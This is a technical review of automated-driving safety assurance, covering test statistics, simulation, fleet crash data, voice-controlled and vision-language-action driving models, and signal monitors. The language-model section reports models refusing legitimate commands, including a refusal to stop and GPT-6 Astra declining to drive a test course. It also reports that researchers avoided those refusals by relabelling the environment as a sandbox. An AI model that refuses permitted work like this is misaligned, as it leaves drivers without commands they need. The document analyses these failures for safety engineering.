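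In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) address the first of these problems and, in part, the second. They want each step of reasoning to be deductive, so that the claim above must be true if the claims below it are. Developers have to write down anything missing as a "side claim" and support it. For the stop-sign detector, the step from a score of 0.90 to the three vehicle requirements would need the side claim that any detector with that score finds the sign in 95 percent of frames, which is false. The list of conditions would need the side claim that nothing else affects the detector, which a reviewer could challenge by pointing to snow.

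Bloomfield and Rushby also ask whether a piece of evidence would look different if the claim were false. One of the measures they discuss is

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

where P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(e | not c) the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Take the claim that the detector works in thick fog. A good detector would almost certainly pass the haze test, say with probability 0.95. But a detector that fails in thick fog might pass too, say with probability 0.6, because the test stops at ε = 0.5. The measure is then 0.35/1.55, or about 0.23. For a test in real thick fog, the probabilities might be 0.95 and 0.05, which gives 0.90. These inputs are guesses, and Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer rough ratings such as "low" and "high". Even rough ratings would show that the haze test is weak evidence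 for this claim.

The safety case that Chen and colleagues propose also takes its defeaters, or objections, from Assurance 2.0. Searching for defeaters counters the natural tendency to look only for evidence of safety. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes counting the resolved defeaters as a simple measure of progress. However, a detector with nine of ten defeaters resolved may still be unsafe if the tenth is that it can't see signs in the rain.

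If an argument depends on ten claims and the developers are 99 percent sure of each, they may be only 90 percent sure that all ten are true. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives different calculations depending on how independent the claims are. Independence matters for the stop-sign detector because one unrealistic rain generator could undermine the data, training and verification claims together.

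Such analysis takes time. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) estimates that three other methods of scoring confidence would take 13 to 26 hours for an argument with about 350 elements. That is little work compared with developing a detector, but the estimate assumes an average of five minutes to judge each piece of evidence. Deciding whether synthetic rain resembles real rain will take much longer.

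Chen and colleagues make the more basic objection that Assurance 2.0 has no standard way to divide a case into parts, so developers may still overlook a whole topic. Their own framework provides one, but no checklist is guaranteed to include every condition on the road. AMLAS therefore also requires developers to monitor their assumptions while the car is in service. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) goes further with a method that updates confidence in the argument itself during operation. A car with the stop-sign detector could compare its detections with a map of known stop signs, and repeated misses on snowy days would show developers that their list of conditions was incomplete.

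## How much testing a claimed failure rate needs

In the stop-sign example, the detector has to find a sign in 95 percent of frames, and the car may miss at most one sign in 500. A test can support these figures only if it contains enough independent trials, and a short calculation gives the minimum number.

### The zero-failure rule

If a component fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent, it gets through *n* trials without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Developers usually want a component that is too unreliable to pass at most one time in 20, which they call 95 percent confidence. This requires

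(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is close to −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. To show that a detector misses fewer than 5 percent of frames, developers need 59 independent frames without a miss. To show that something fails less than once in 100 million hours, they need 300 million hours without a failure, which would take 1,000 cars about 34 years of driving day and night.

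The shortest test also rejects many good components. A detector that misses only 1 percent of frames has just a 55 percent chance of getting through 59 frames without a miss. Developers can plan a longer test that allows one miss in 93 frames or two in 124, but they must choose the test before they start. If they plan for 59 frames and extend the test to 93 only after seeing a miss, a detector with a 5 percent miss rate passes 7.5 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. For this reason, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, rule out extending a failed test of this kind. Depending on how severe the failure could have been, the developers have to modify the system and restart the test from zero.

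### Why the hardware target does not transfer

ISO 26262 sets a target of one failure in 100 million hours for random hardware faults that violate an ASIL D safety goal. Demonstrating this rate by driving would take 300 million hours, so engineers calculate it from the known failure rates of the individual parts and the share of faults that the diagnostics catch.

ISO 26262 sets no such target for software, whose errors are systematic. A network with fixed weights normally makes the same mistake whenever it receives the same image, so its failure rate depends on how often it receives images that it gets wrong. A network that misses snow-covered signs will fail more often in Helsinki than in Phoenix.

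The units don't match either, because the hardware target is set per hour and a detector's misses are counted per frame. At 30 frames a second, a detector processes 108,000 frames an hour. If every missed frame counted as a failure, the hardware target would allow one miss in about 11 trillion frames. The detector doesn't need to be that good, because a single missed frame seldom harms anyone. Its target should be based on the harm its errors can cause when it is used in the car.

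### Frames are not independent trials

Suppose a sign is visible for 60 frames as the car approaches, and the car stops if the detector finds the sign in at least half of them. If the detector misses 5 percent of frames at random, the chance that it misses more than 30 of the 60, and the car fails to stop, is far below one in a billion. If the misses are instead concentrated on one sign in 20, the car misses 25 times as many signs as the limit allows, even though the miss rate per frame is still 5 percent.

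Real detectors lie somewhere between these extremes. Survey statisticians have a formula for the number of independent observations that a clustered sample is worth:

effective number = number of frames / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

where *m* is the number of frames per sign and *ρ* is the correlation between errors in frames of the same sign. A test with 60 frames of each of 100 signs has 6,000 frames. With a correlation of 0.1 they are worth about 870 independent frames, with 0.5 about 200, and with 1 only 100. Developers can estimate the correlation from their own results. Until they have done so, they should count each sign once.

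The test must therefore include about 1,500 different signs, with no misses, to support the limit of one missed sign in 500. The roughly 1,300 different signs in the German benchmark's training images would be too few even if every one were a stop sign.

Errors on different signs can also share a cause, because all the signs from one drive are filmed with the same camera, in the same weather and with the same dirt on the lens. A good test set has a few signs from each of many drives, made on different days, in different towns and with several cars. Developers could pick the signs at random from a map of the operational design domain, so that nobody favours the ones that are easy to film.

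Testers also need enough signs in each important condition. If one sign in ten appears in rain, a detector that finds 98 percent of signs in dry weather and 68 percent in rain still averages 95 percent. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), which deals with this problem for lidar detectors, reports that none of the earlier work it reviews examined whether a target met in one condition is also met in another. The safe course is to apply the zero-failure rule separately to rain, fog, darkness and any other condition in which the detector might do worse.

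### From an acceptable risk to a test distance

In ISO 21448, the acceptance criterion is the highest risk that people will accept. The validation target is a value that developers use to argue that the system meets this criterion, such as a distance driven without a dangerous event.

Abbaspour and colleagues summarise several grounds that the standard lists for accepting a risk. Developers may argue that the new system is at least as good as what it replaces, or that it prevents more harm than it adds. They may also argue that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable, or that it is small compared with the lowest natural death rate of any age group.

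An annex to ISO 21448 gives an example for automatic emergency braking, where the hazard is that the car brakes for no reason and another car runs into it. The benchmark is how often human drivers cause rear-end collisions, which developers can calculate by dividing the distance all vehicles travel in a year by the number of such collisions. Betschinske and colleagues find this benchmark too strict because most false braking does not cause a collision, but also too lenient because emergency braking does not prevent every rear-end collision that humans would cause.

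The annex then relates the accepted rate of harm to the rate of false braking:

accepted rate of harm = rate of false braking × P(exposed) × P(not controllable) × P(severe)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that society accepts one injury crash from false braking in 10 million kilometres. Another car is close behind in 10 percent of false braking events, its driver fails to avoid a crash in 20 percent of those, and a quarter of the crashes injure someone. The product of the three probabilities is 0.005, so the car may brake falsely once in 50,000 kilometres. By the zero-failure rule, the validation target is 150,000 kilometres without false braking. Testing the injury crash rate directly would require 30 million kilometres without such a crash.

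The saving depends entirely on the three probabilities. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, criticise the annex for taking them as known from field data, because they can depend on the system. For instance, a car meets more lorries if its system chooses motorways more often. The formula also covers only one kind of dangerous behaviour. If sudden swerving can cause the same injuries, it has to share the accepted rate with the first behaviour, and an equal split doubles the test distance for each. Putze and colleagues also point out that the binding part of ISO 21448 does not require numbers, so a developer may judge every risk qualitatively.

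### Ways to shorten the test

Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways to reduce road testing and concluded that none can fully replace it. They acknowledge that their ratings are subjective, but the zero-failure rule makes the trade-offs easy to see.

Developers can shorten the test by splitting the claim into how often a scenario occurs and how often the system fails in it. A direct test of a limit of one missed stop sign in 10,000 miles takes 30,000 miles. The car passes the required 1,500 signs over that distance, but in a district with four signs a mile it would pass them in 375 miles. Developers must then estimate both the miss rate and the frequency of signs, and the permitted chances of error add up. To keep 95 percent confidence overall, they could test each estimate at 97.5 percent, which raises the number of signs to about 1,840. They must also show that the signs in this district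 are as hard to detect as those elsewhere.

ISO 34505 (ISO, 2025) provides a procedure for turning scenarios into test cases and judging them by criteria such as frequency, criticality and complexity. Different scenarios can also justify different limits. In tests of a driving model with noisy sensor data, *When and How Severely* (2026) found a single noise limit too strict for four of six scenarios. It adds that two disturbances with the same average error in the planned path can carry different risks if one concentrates its errors in the most severe cases.

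Redundant channels can save more testing if their errors are independent. If a camera and a lidar each miss one object in 1,000, developers can then test each channel with 3,000 objects instead of testing the pair with 3 million. But they have to support the claim of independence. To show that the lidar misses fewer than 1 percent of the objects that the camera misses, they need 300 camera misses, which takes about 300,000 objects. Testing the pair directly with 300,000 objects would show the same thing, that fewer than one object in 100,000 is missed by both channels. Testing the channels separately saves effort only if the developers can collect camera misses easily or can rule out shared causes by analysing the design.

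Developers can count prior evidence toward the required distance. If an earlier version drove 100,000 of the required 150,000 kilometres without false braking, the new version must drive another 50,000 if developers count all of that distance, or 100,000 if they count half. No general rule says how much to count for a retrained network, because the new version may fail in places where the old one worked. Developers could also lower the required confidence from 95 to 90 percent, which cuts the distance by almost a quarter but doubles the chance of approving a system whose true failure rate is at the limit.

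Some road testing is always needed, but for automated driving the formula can give distances too long to drive in practice. Betschinske and colleagues quote a suggestion from a draft of ISO/TS 5083, a specification for automated driving, that cars that drive themselves under limited conditions get about as much road testing as today's driver assistance. That is a practical compromise, and the remaining evidence has to come from other sources, mostly simulation.

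### When simulation counts as evidence

A computer can run a million simulated approaches to a stop sign overnight. The result applies to real roads only as far as the simulation fails where the real car would fail:

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + rate at which the simulation passes and the real car fails

Developers can estimate the last term by repeating simulated tests on a track. If 3,000 pairs of tests show no such disagreement, developers can be 95 percent confident that its rate is below one in 1,000. Even with the million simulated runs, statistics alone then can't support a claim much stronger than one failure in 1,000. Developers who want to claim more need physical reasons to trust the simulation, such as the well-understood relation between tyre grip and braking distance. Such reasons are much harder to give for how a neural network reacts to artificial rain.

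ISO (2026) published ISO/PAS 34506, a scheme for qualifying simulators, on 7 October. It covers both open-loop tests, where the driving software processes fixed input, and closed-loop tests, where the software's actions change what it sees next. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* lists three levels of qualification, which cover how well the simulator performs, how its makers developed it and how testers use it. Manufacturers can use the result to support type approval under UN Regulation No. 185, which requires a combination of virtual, track and road tests, as well as evidence that the test environments are credible.

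The scheme does not apply to individual simulation models, such as those of a sensor or the vehicle's dynamics, or to the performance of the driving system. For the stop-sign detector, the camera and weather models matter most. A developer with a qualified simulator still has to show that simulated rain affects the detector as real rain does.

### Crash statistics from a driverless fleet

The largest body of road evidence comes from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. Its latest comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Loupia (2026) reported that September in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* that Waymo now also expresses the results as crashes avoided, including 841 with injuries.

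| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | Range from chance variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |

The ranges are 95 percent intervals calculated from the number of Waymo crashes, with the benchmark treated as exact. The first range is wide because it is based on about three crashes. Human drivers would have had about 58. All three outcomes include crashes that other road users caused.

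The benchmark comes from police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas, excluding motorways. Waymo weights it towards the districts where its cars drive most. For injuries, Waymo also adds unreported crashes, an estimated 32 percent of the total. Without that addition, the reduction would still be about 74 percent. Waymo could not adjust for the time of day, and its cities get little or no snow.

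*Rise of the machines* (2026), an independent study from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, supports the direction of the result. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read the crash reports and judged which incidents a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. The rate was 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68 percent with an interval from 60 to 75 percent. The reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix but 35 percent in San Francisco. Waymo supplied the mileage data, and about half of the cars in these crashes were empty, which partly explains why fewer people were hurt. An earlier comparison, cited in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), found 80 percent fewer injury crashes after only 7.1 million miles, so the advantage has lasted as the fleet has grown.

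Deaths are too rare to compare separately. The human drivers in the study by Teoh and colleagues were involved in about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles. To show a lower rate, a fleet would need to drive 136 million miles with no fatal crashes, 215 million with one or 285 million with two, regardless of who caused the crashes. Waymo considers its mileage still too small for this comparison.

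These figures are strong evidence that the whole system, including its sensors, software, maintenance and remote assistance, has fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the streets where it operates. They cannot show how reliable any one component is. If the camera network missed one pedestrian in 100 but lidar and radar detected the ones it missed, the crash rate would be the same as if the network had missed none. A carmaker that put this network into a car with only a camera could not use the fleet's record as evidence that the car was safe.

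The figures also do not establish that the next software version is safe, because they combine many versions. A new version would need about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that it beats the human benchmark. Waymo's fleet drives millions of miles a week, so it could cover that distance within weeks, but only after the release. The new version would need roughly another 271 million miles without a serious crash to show that it is no worse than the fleet's own record of about three in 271 million miles. Waymo therefore bases its release decisions on a separate safety case and uses the crash statistics to check that process afterwards.

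## Language models and vision-language models in driving functions

Companies and researchers are now testing language models, vision-language models and vision-language-action models (VLAs) in roles that affect how a car moves. A vision-language model accepts images as well as text, and a VLA turns images and text into driving commands. A language model accepts any sentence, and the carmaker usually buys it from a company that trained it for many other purposes, whereas the developers of a stop-sign detector choose the data for its one task.

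### Four uses and the harm they can do

The same language model can be nearly harmless in one role and dangerous in another:

| Use | Example | How an error could injure someone | Main safety argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infotainment | Choosing music | The sound covers a warning | Isolation |
| Explanation | Telling the driver why the car slowed down | The driver trusts a system that has just made a mistake | Text based on the driving software's own records |
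| Advice | Telling the driver that it is safe to overtake | The driver follows wrong advice | Block such advice, or set requirements for the model |
| Control | Turning "go faster" into a command | The car moves dangerously | A checker, plus requirements for whatever it cannot test |

A language model's explanation of a car's action can affect safety even though the car has already acted. If the car brakes for a shadow and the model generates the explanation that it braked for a pedestrian, the driver has less reason to watch the system closely. A language model can produce a plausible reason without access to the real one, so the explanation should come from what the driving software recorded when the car braked.

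Developers can add an advice function by accident, because an assistant that answers general questions will also answer "Can I overtake here?" unless something prevents it.

### When the carmaker buys the model

In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) distinguish two kinds of safety work. Downstream safety is the traditional kind, in which engineers assess a system in its context of use, including the road layout, speed limits and weather. Upstream safety covers questions about a general-purpose model apart from any particular application, such as whether it could evade human control or tell someone how to make a bomb.

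A carmaker needs safety evidence for both the model and the car that uses it, but good results from the model developer's tests are weak evidence that the car is safe. A model that never explains how to make a bomb may still confuse left and right. The developer has no reason to test whether an instruction to slow down reaches the brakes within a second, and the carmaker cannot inspect how the developer trained the model.

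The developers of the stop-sign detector could write requirements for the training images and check the images against them. A carmaker that buys a language model usually cannot see the training text, so it cannot trace a safety requirement to the data and loses much of the evidence available for the detector. It can fine-tune the model on driving commands, but *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* cites 2023 research in which fine-tuning had unintended effects even with data that looked harmless.

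A model that runs on the supplier's servers can also change without notice. If the supplier replaces the model or adjusts its filters, the carmaker's test results are for a system that is no longer in use. The contract should fix the version and require notice before any change. Running a copy with fixed weights in the car prevents unannounced changes, but the carmaker still lacks the training data.

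A model that runs on a server still belongs in the safety case, because the scope of ISO/PAS 8800 includes interactions with AI outside the vehicle (ISO, 2024). However, ISO describes the document as covering the principles of established kinds of machine learning but not the details of any particular method, so it offers little specific help.

### The Talk2Drive study

In June 2026, Feakins and colleagues at the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover published a safety study of Talk2Drive, an open-source system that lets a driver control a car by voice. The system works in three steps:

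1. Whisper, a speech recognition model from OpenAI, transcribes what the driver says.
2. A language model reads the transcript, together with a prompt for the driving scenario, and selects a command script.
3. The computer runs the script, which operates the vehicle.

Feakins and colleagues tested four language models in a sandbox, with 30 commands for each. Ten commands concerned motorway driving, ten an intersection and ten parking. Someone spoke each command into a laptop's noise-cancelling microphone. The researchers measured the delays and compared the chosen script with the one that a simple keyword rule would select. The table also shows how far a car travels during each delay at 30 m/s (108 km/h):

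| Model | Mean delay | Distance | Worst delay | Distance | Agreement with keyword rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 55 m | 4.6 s | 138 m | 17 of 30 (57%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 93 m | 4.5 s | 136 m | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 110 m | 5.2 s | 157 m | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 s | 525 m | 105.1 s | 3,152 m | 19 of 30 (63%) |

Gemini's mean delay covers only the language model, while all the other delays include speech recognition. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 75 metres to stop from 30 m/s. With GPT-5.2's mean delay, it would travel 168 metres after the driver finished speaking. A faster language model would remove only part of the delay, because speech recognition alone took 1.2 to 1.6 seconds on average, during which the car would travel 36 to 49 metres.

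A safety case also needs a limit on the longest delay, and a test of 30 commands cannot establish one. Even if the researchers had set a six-second limit in advance and every command had met it, the zero-failure rule would show only that fewer than about one in ten commands exceed the limit.

The agreement figures are harder to interpret, because the keyword rule is not a correct answer key. For "Please speed up", the rule and all four models selected a lane change to the left. That counts as full agreement, although a driver who says this may only want to go faster. The sample of 30 commands is also too small to rank the models. The 95 percent intervals for the lowest and highest scores overlap, at about 37 to 75 percent and about 51 to 85 percent.

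In the Claude test, Whisper returned an empty transcript when someone said "Slow down and move to the right lane", and the system still selected a lane change to the left. Conventional software could have rejected the empty transcript before it reached the model. In the GPT-5.2 test, Whisper transcribed an English parking request as Welsh, and the system again selected a command.

The failure most relevant to safety occurred at the intersection, where the driver said "Stop here please" and GPT-3.5 Turbo returned a message that it could not assist with that request. The other three models returned a decision to stop.

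Feakins and colleagues present these results as proof that such failures can happen, and make no claim about how often they would happen on the road. The study supports that limited conclusion well, since one refusal is enough to disprove a claim that the model always obeys a request to stop. It gives weaker support to their broader conclusion that models which reason before answering are entirely unsuitable for cars, because they completed the test with only one such model, a preview version, and gave up on another that was too slow. All four models have since been superseded.

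### Delays with newer and smaller models

Newer general-purpose models are still slow when they drive. In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026) connected four of them to a real Toyota Corolla in September 2026. Each model received camera images and set the steering and speed, up to 3.5 m/s, on a 127-metre course between cones. A safety driver kept a foot over the brake. GPT-6 Astra finished the course on its second attempt, in 4 minutes and 44 seconds. No other model got halfway, and the safety driver ended all ten failed attempts by braking.

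The median time between a model's previous action and its next driving command ranged from 4.9 seconds for Astra to 22.2 seconds for Claude Fable 5.1. At 30 m/s, a car would travel 147 metres in the shorter time and 666 metres in the longer. The car could keep moving while the model was thinking, so the model often acted on an old image. When Astra acted, its car had typically moved about 4 metres since the latest image it had seen was taken. Ramabadran and colleagues ran only one trial of up to three attempts per model, so the results do not reliably rank the models, but they do show that general-purpose models can now complete a simple driving task.

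A smaller model that runs on a local computer can respond sooner. In *Talk to Me, Jarvis*, Henel, Werner and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model to recognise commands for a driverless racing car. In a test with written commands, the model ran on a laptop without relying on a network and took 1.39 seconds on average to classify each command. A car moving at 30 m/s travels about 42 metres in that time, which does not include speech recognition.

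The model classified 97.63 percent of the 337 test sentences correctly, making 8 errors. At that rate, a driver who gives ten commands a day would encounter an error about every four days. The error rate could be higher with real speech. GPT-4 generated most of the data by paraphrasing a small set of sentences, so the test probably contained close variants of the training sentences. Henel and colleagues also found cloud models slower and less accurate, but those models were older, had no fine-tuning and were tested on a different set of 85 sentences. The racing system supplements the classifier with a fixed list of commands. An operator confirms each command, and the base station checks it before sending it to the car.

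For a function that must react within a fraction of a second, developers can use the large model only during training. *LSRE* (2025) describes a small model that learned to detect risky traffic situations from the guidance of a large vision-language model. The large model, running in the cloud, took a median of 2,917 milliseconds to judge a new image, while the small one took 9.44 milliseconds. At 30 m/s, a vehicle travels 88 metres during the first delay and 28 centimetres during the second. The small model can inherit the large one's mistakes, so its developers still need test data that people have labelled independently. Without a filter, the small model also had a false-alarm rate of 8.29 percent in normal driving, which is far too high for its alarms to trigger hard braking.

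Another approach is to accept the delay and give each decision an expiry condition. In *Steins;Gate Drive*, Qiu and Schotten (2026) have the language model choose a plan early and specify when the plan is valid, when to abandon it, and a fallback. For example, a plan to overtake might be valid only while the left lane is clear and the lorry ahead keeps its speed. Fast conventional software would then have to check these conditions in every control cycle. A late answer from the language model could make the car miss a chance to overtake, but it could not make the car pull out into occupied space, provided that the conditions are complete and the sensors measure them correctly.

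### Refusals and value alignment

A faster model could still refuse to stop. ISO/PAS 8800 deals with this kind of problem under value alignment. Feakins and colleagues quote its definition, which requires the AI system's behaviour to agree "with human values and with the expected human intent of the system". The document suggests five measures, and they considered what each would mean for a language model:

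- Adversarial testing means searching for inputs that make the model behave badly. The model's developer and the carmaker can both do this.
- An ethical framework gives the team a method for arguing that the system is ethically acceptable.
- Value specification tells the model how to behave, usually through written instructions in its prompt. Nobody can assume that the model will follow them in a car until someone has tested it there.
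- Reward modelling trains the model on people's judgements of its answers. It is expensive, and usually only the model's developer can do it.
- Robustness testing checks the model on a well-defined task, such as choosing the right command when the driver uses unusual words.

Feakins and colleagues find this treatment too brief for language models. In the August 2024 draft of the document, ISO lists a section called "Alignment of intention" that takes up about a page at most, in an annex that contains guidance but no requirements.

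They also built a safety argument for one hazard, delayed steering, with one branch for misalignment and one for slow responses. The misalignment branch covers the choice of model, its evaluation and its guardrails. They left this branch incomplete because the tests had revealed errors and nobody had specified how a run-time monitor would recognise a misaligned answer.

The refusal to stop also shows that the definition combines aims that can conflict. Developers train language models to decline requests that might cause harm. This is useful in a chatbot, but in a car it can block a command that the driver needs. The car should still refuse some commands, such as one to overtake before a blind bend. "Aligned" is therefore too vague for a safety requirement, and developers have to state what the car must do in each case.

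A safety requirement might be that the car starts to slow down within one second of a spoken request to stop, whatever the language model outputs. A small recogniser for a few fixed phrases could trigger this without the model. The recogniser might also react to a voice on the radio, so it should slow the car gently, and the brake pedal must always work.

Newer models still sometimes refuse to drive. During the development of DrivingBench, GPT-6 Astra often refused to drive an empty car park course, especially when the software reported that the vehicle was real. When Ramabadran and colleagues assured it that a licensed driver was ready to brake, it refused even earlier. In a separate test that they cite, the same model refused only 2 of 100 harmful instructions to a robot arm.

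Astra drove consistently after the team removed most references to a physical vehicle from the software's messages and added "sandbox" to the control software's name. This solution was reasonable for an experiment with a safety driver, but it would be a weak basis for a safety case, because a new status message that mentions a real car might bring the refusals back.

### Vision-language-action models

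In Talk2Drive, the language model chooses a script without processing images of the road. A vision-language-action model (VLA) converts camera images and the passenger's instruction into a common numerical form, processes them together, and produces a driving action, often a short path that conventional software then follows. Many VLAs also produce a written explanation of the action.

A vision-language-action (VLA) model has the same main difficulty as other end-to-end networks: engineers cannot test its perception and planning separately. It also adds a hazard, because the passenger's words influence the driving. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that obeys an instruction to reverse without checking what is behind it.

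They developed reusable argument patterns for this hazard and applied them to SimLingo, a camera-based research VLA that drives in the CARLA simulator. They began with a conventional hazard analysis covering five functions, including reaching the destination and rejecting dangerous instructions, and nine driving situations, such as changing lanes, overtaking and reversing. A conventional analysis covers only what can go wrong, so they added "safe events", which describe what should happen when the car follows a safe instruction.

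The top claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use. Two of the claims below it each have their own pattern:

- SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions.
- SimLingo accepts safe and suitable instructions.

Each pattern divides its claim by driving situation, such as an intersection. In the final step, developers search the system's documents and outputs for evidence for each lowest-level claim.

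The structure is useful because whether an instruction is safe depends on the traffic. "Turn right" may be safe now but dangerous two seconds later, when a cyclist comes alongside. An argument that only listed forbidden phrases would not cover such cases.

The evidence is much weaker than the top claim suggests. The argument applies only to the simulator, where other vehicles and pedestrians behave randomly, while real pedestrians react to the car and to each other. None of the five functions has a numerical target, so an assessor cannot tell how many dangerous instructions SimLingo may obey before the claim fails. Searching for evidence after writing the claims also makes it tempting to accept whatever exists. Yu and colleagues leave ambiguous and malicious instructions, conflicting sensor data and the model's uncertainty to future work. These gaps are too large for the case to support driving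 on a real road, but developers could reuse the patterns with better evidence.

### Testing whether the instruction matters

A vision-language-action model that ignores all instructions would appear to reject every dangerous one. It would also appear to obey a safe instruction whenever the passenger asked for what the model was going to do anyway. Testing the two SimLingo claims therefore requires comparing the model's behavior under different instructions in the same scene.

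You, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Language2Drive*, provide such a test. They run each scene twice from the same starting conditions, for example once with the instruction to turn left and once with the instruction to go straight on. Both actions are safe and possible. If s₀ and s₁ are 1 for a successful run and 0 for a failed one, the two scores are

individual success = average of (s₀ + s₁) / 2

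paired success = average of s₀ × s₁

A model that always turns left has an individual success rate of 50 percent and a paired success rate of zero. The difference between the two rates is half the share of pairs in which exactly one run succeeds.

In CARLA tests by You and colleagues, 93.2 percent of the main systems' successful runs were paired with a failed run under the other instruction. None of these systems completed both runs of a pair with all three wordings of the instructions. Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5, tested in scenes reconstructed from real roads, never hit anything or left the road, but its paired success rate was zero.

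Good driving scores cannot support a claim that a vision-language-action model (VLA) follows instructions. Ignoring an instruction such as "stop, there's a child" can be dangerous, though ignoring a passenger's choice of route is usually harmless. Developers who want to claim that a VLA rejects dangerous instructions should also run each test scene with a safe instruction, and count the rejection of a dangerous instruction only if the car obeys the safe one.

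### VLAs on the road in 2026

VLAs have already reached customers. The Chinese carmaker XPENG began the full rollout of its second-generation VLA on 22 September 2026, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG Rolls Out Second-Generation VLA Across Its Lineup* (2026). On 30 November it introduced a way to run the model on Orin-X chips, according to Sia's *XPENG Introduces TuringPAI, Bringing Second-Generation VLA Models to Orin-X Chips* (2026). If XPENG compresses the model for these chips, it needs to repeat its tests on the chips, as the stop-sign developers do after converting their detector.

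XPENG has tested its second-generation VLA (vision-language-action) system in Germany, the Netherlands and France since July and plans the first global deliveries for the first half of 2027, according to *小鹏披露第二代VLA进展* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The company says a new automated process has made training 10 to 12 times as fast, but it has not disclosed the test conditions or the version used for comparison. Faster training makes it easier to produce new models, each of which needs new safety evidence.

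A safety argument needs more than test countries and training speed. An assessor would want to know where the system may operate, which hazards a separate checker covers, how often the model misses people, and how it responds to paired instructions. In the European tests, XPENG offers the system as driver assistance for cities, so its safety also depends on the driver watching the road and taking over in time. The hazard analysis must show that drivers can do this when the car makes a sudden mistake after hours of driving well.

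Wayve, which has tested a VLA called LINGO-2 on public roads, has published more about how to argue that a system is safe. Its researchers helped write the safety case framework by Chen and colleagues, but an assessor of a particular car would still need the completed case and its test results.

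## Roadside systems: signal controllers, cameras and messages to vehicles

Roadside engineers separated complex controllers from simple safety devices long before cars had neural networks. A modern signal cabinet contains a controller that decides which lights to show and an independent monitor that checks the lamps. This separation makes it fairly easy to add learned signal timing to a junction, but it does not protect against a camera that overlooks a pedestrian or a wrong message from the junction to a car.

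### The conflict monitor

The controller sends commands to electronic switches, which power the red, yellow and green lamps. The conflict monitor, also known as a malfunction management unit, measures the voltage on the lamp circuits and compares it with a stored table of permitted combinations. If two crossing streams of traffic both have a green light, the monitor reacts within about half a second, whatever caused the fault. Relays then disconnect the lamps from the controller's switches and connect them to a separate flasher.

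A cabinet specification from the Louisiana Division of Administration lists the main parts: 16 lamp switches, eight transfer relays, a flasher and a 16-channel monitor. Sixteen channels form only 120 pairs, so a technician can create a conflict on every pair and check that the monitor responds. The Washington State Department of Transportation's *Test Method T 423* (2024) gives the procedure for testing the monitor supplied with each cabinet.

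In the United States, the equipment follows NEMA TS 2, a standard from the electrical manufacturers' association. The active edition is *Traffic Controller Assemblies with NTCIP Requirements* (2021). Road authorities also follow a federal manual, which states can amend. California's version of the chapter on flashing signals, Caltrans' *Flashing Operation of Traffic Control Signals* (2026), requires an independent flasher that keeps working if someone removes the controller, the monitor or both. During flashing operation, all green lamps must go dark except certain permanently lit arrows, and conflicting approaches may not both flash yellow. Texas is stricter. Under TxDOT's *Traffic Signals Manual*, every approach should flash red after a malfunction.

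The European standard for controllers is EN 12675, CEN's *Traffic signal controllers* (2017), which CEN confirmed in July 2024. It lists four hazards to consider: a missing red light, green lights for conflicting traffic, a wrong sequence and wrong timing. After a major fault, the controller must show flashing yellow or switch the signals off. EN 50556, CENELEC's *Road traffic signal systems* (2018), covers the electrical side. Its failure mode analysis examines every way the equipment can fail, to ensure that dangerous signal states cannot occur or do not persist. The German version, DIN's *Road traffic signal systems* (2019), is also current.

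EN 50556 describes newer layouts in which each signal has its own electronics and sometimes its own power supply. In the older layout, the safety equipment can cut power to all the lamps from inside the cabinet. In the newer layouts, safety data must travel between the cabinet and the signals, so the message faults that affect cars matter here too. The standard refers to EN 50159, the railway standard for safety-related communication.

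Flashing signals are safer than conflicting greens but still risky. In California, pedestrian signals go dark in flashing mode, and the monitor may start that mode at any moment. Someone halfway across then depends on drivers to stop. The developers should therefore not let the camera network trigger flashing merely because its output for an image is uncertain. Having the controller keep the cars at red for longer is safer.

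### Keeping learned timing outside the safety case

EN 50556 provides a useful boundary for a learned program that uses queue lengths to recommend which stream should get the next green light. The standard separates "traffic safety data", which directly affect road users' safety, from data that someone could change without causing unacceptable danger. The safety data would include minimum green times, yellow times, the gap between one stream's green and the next, and the time for pedestrians to clear the road.

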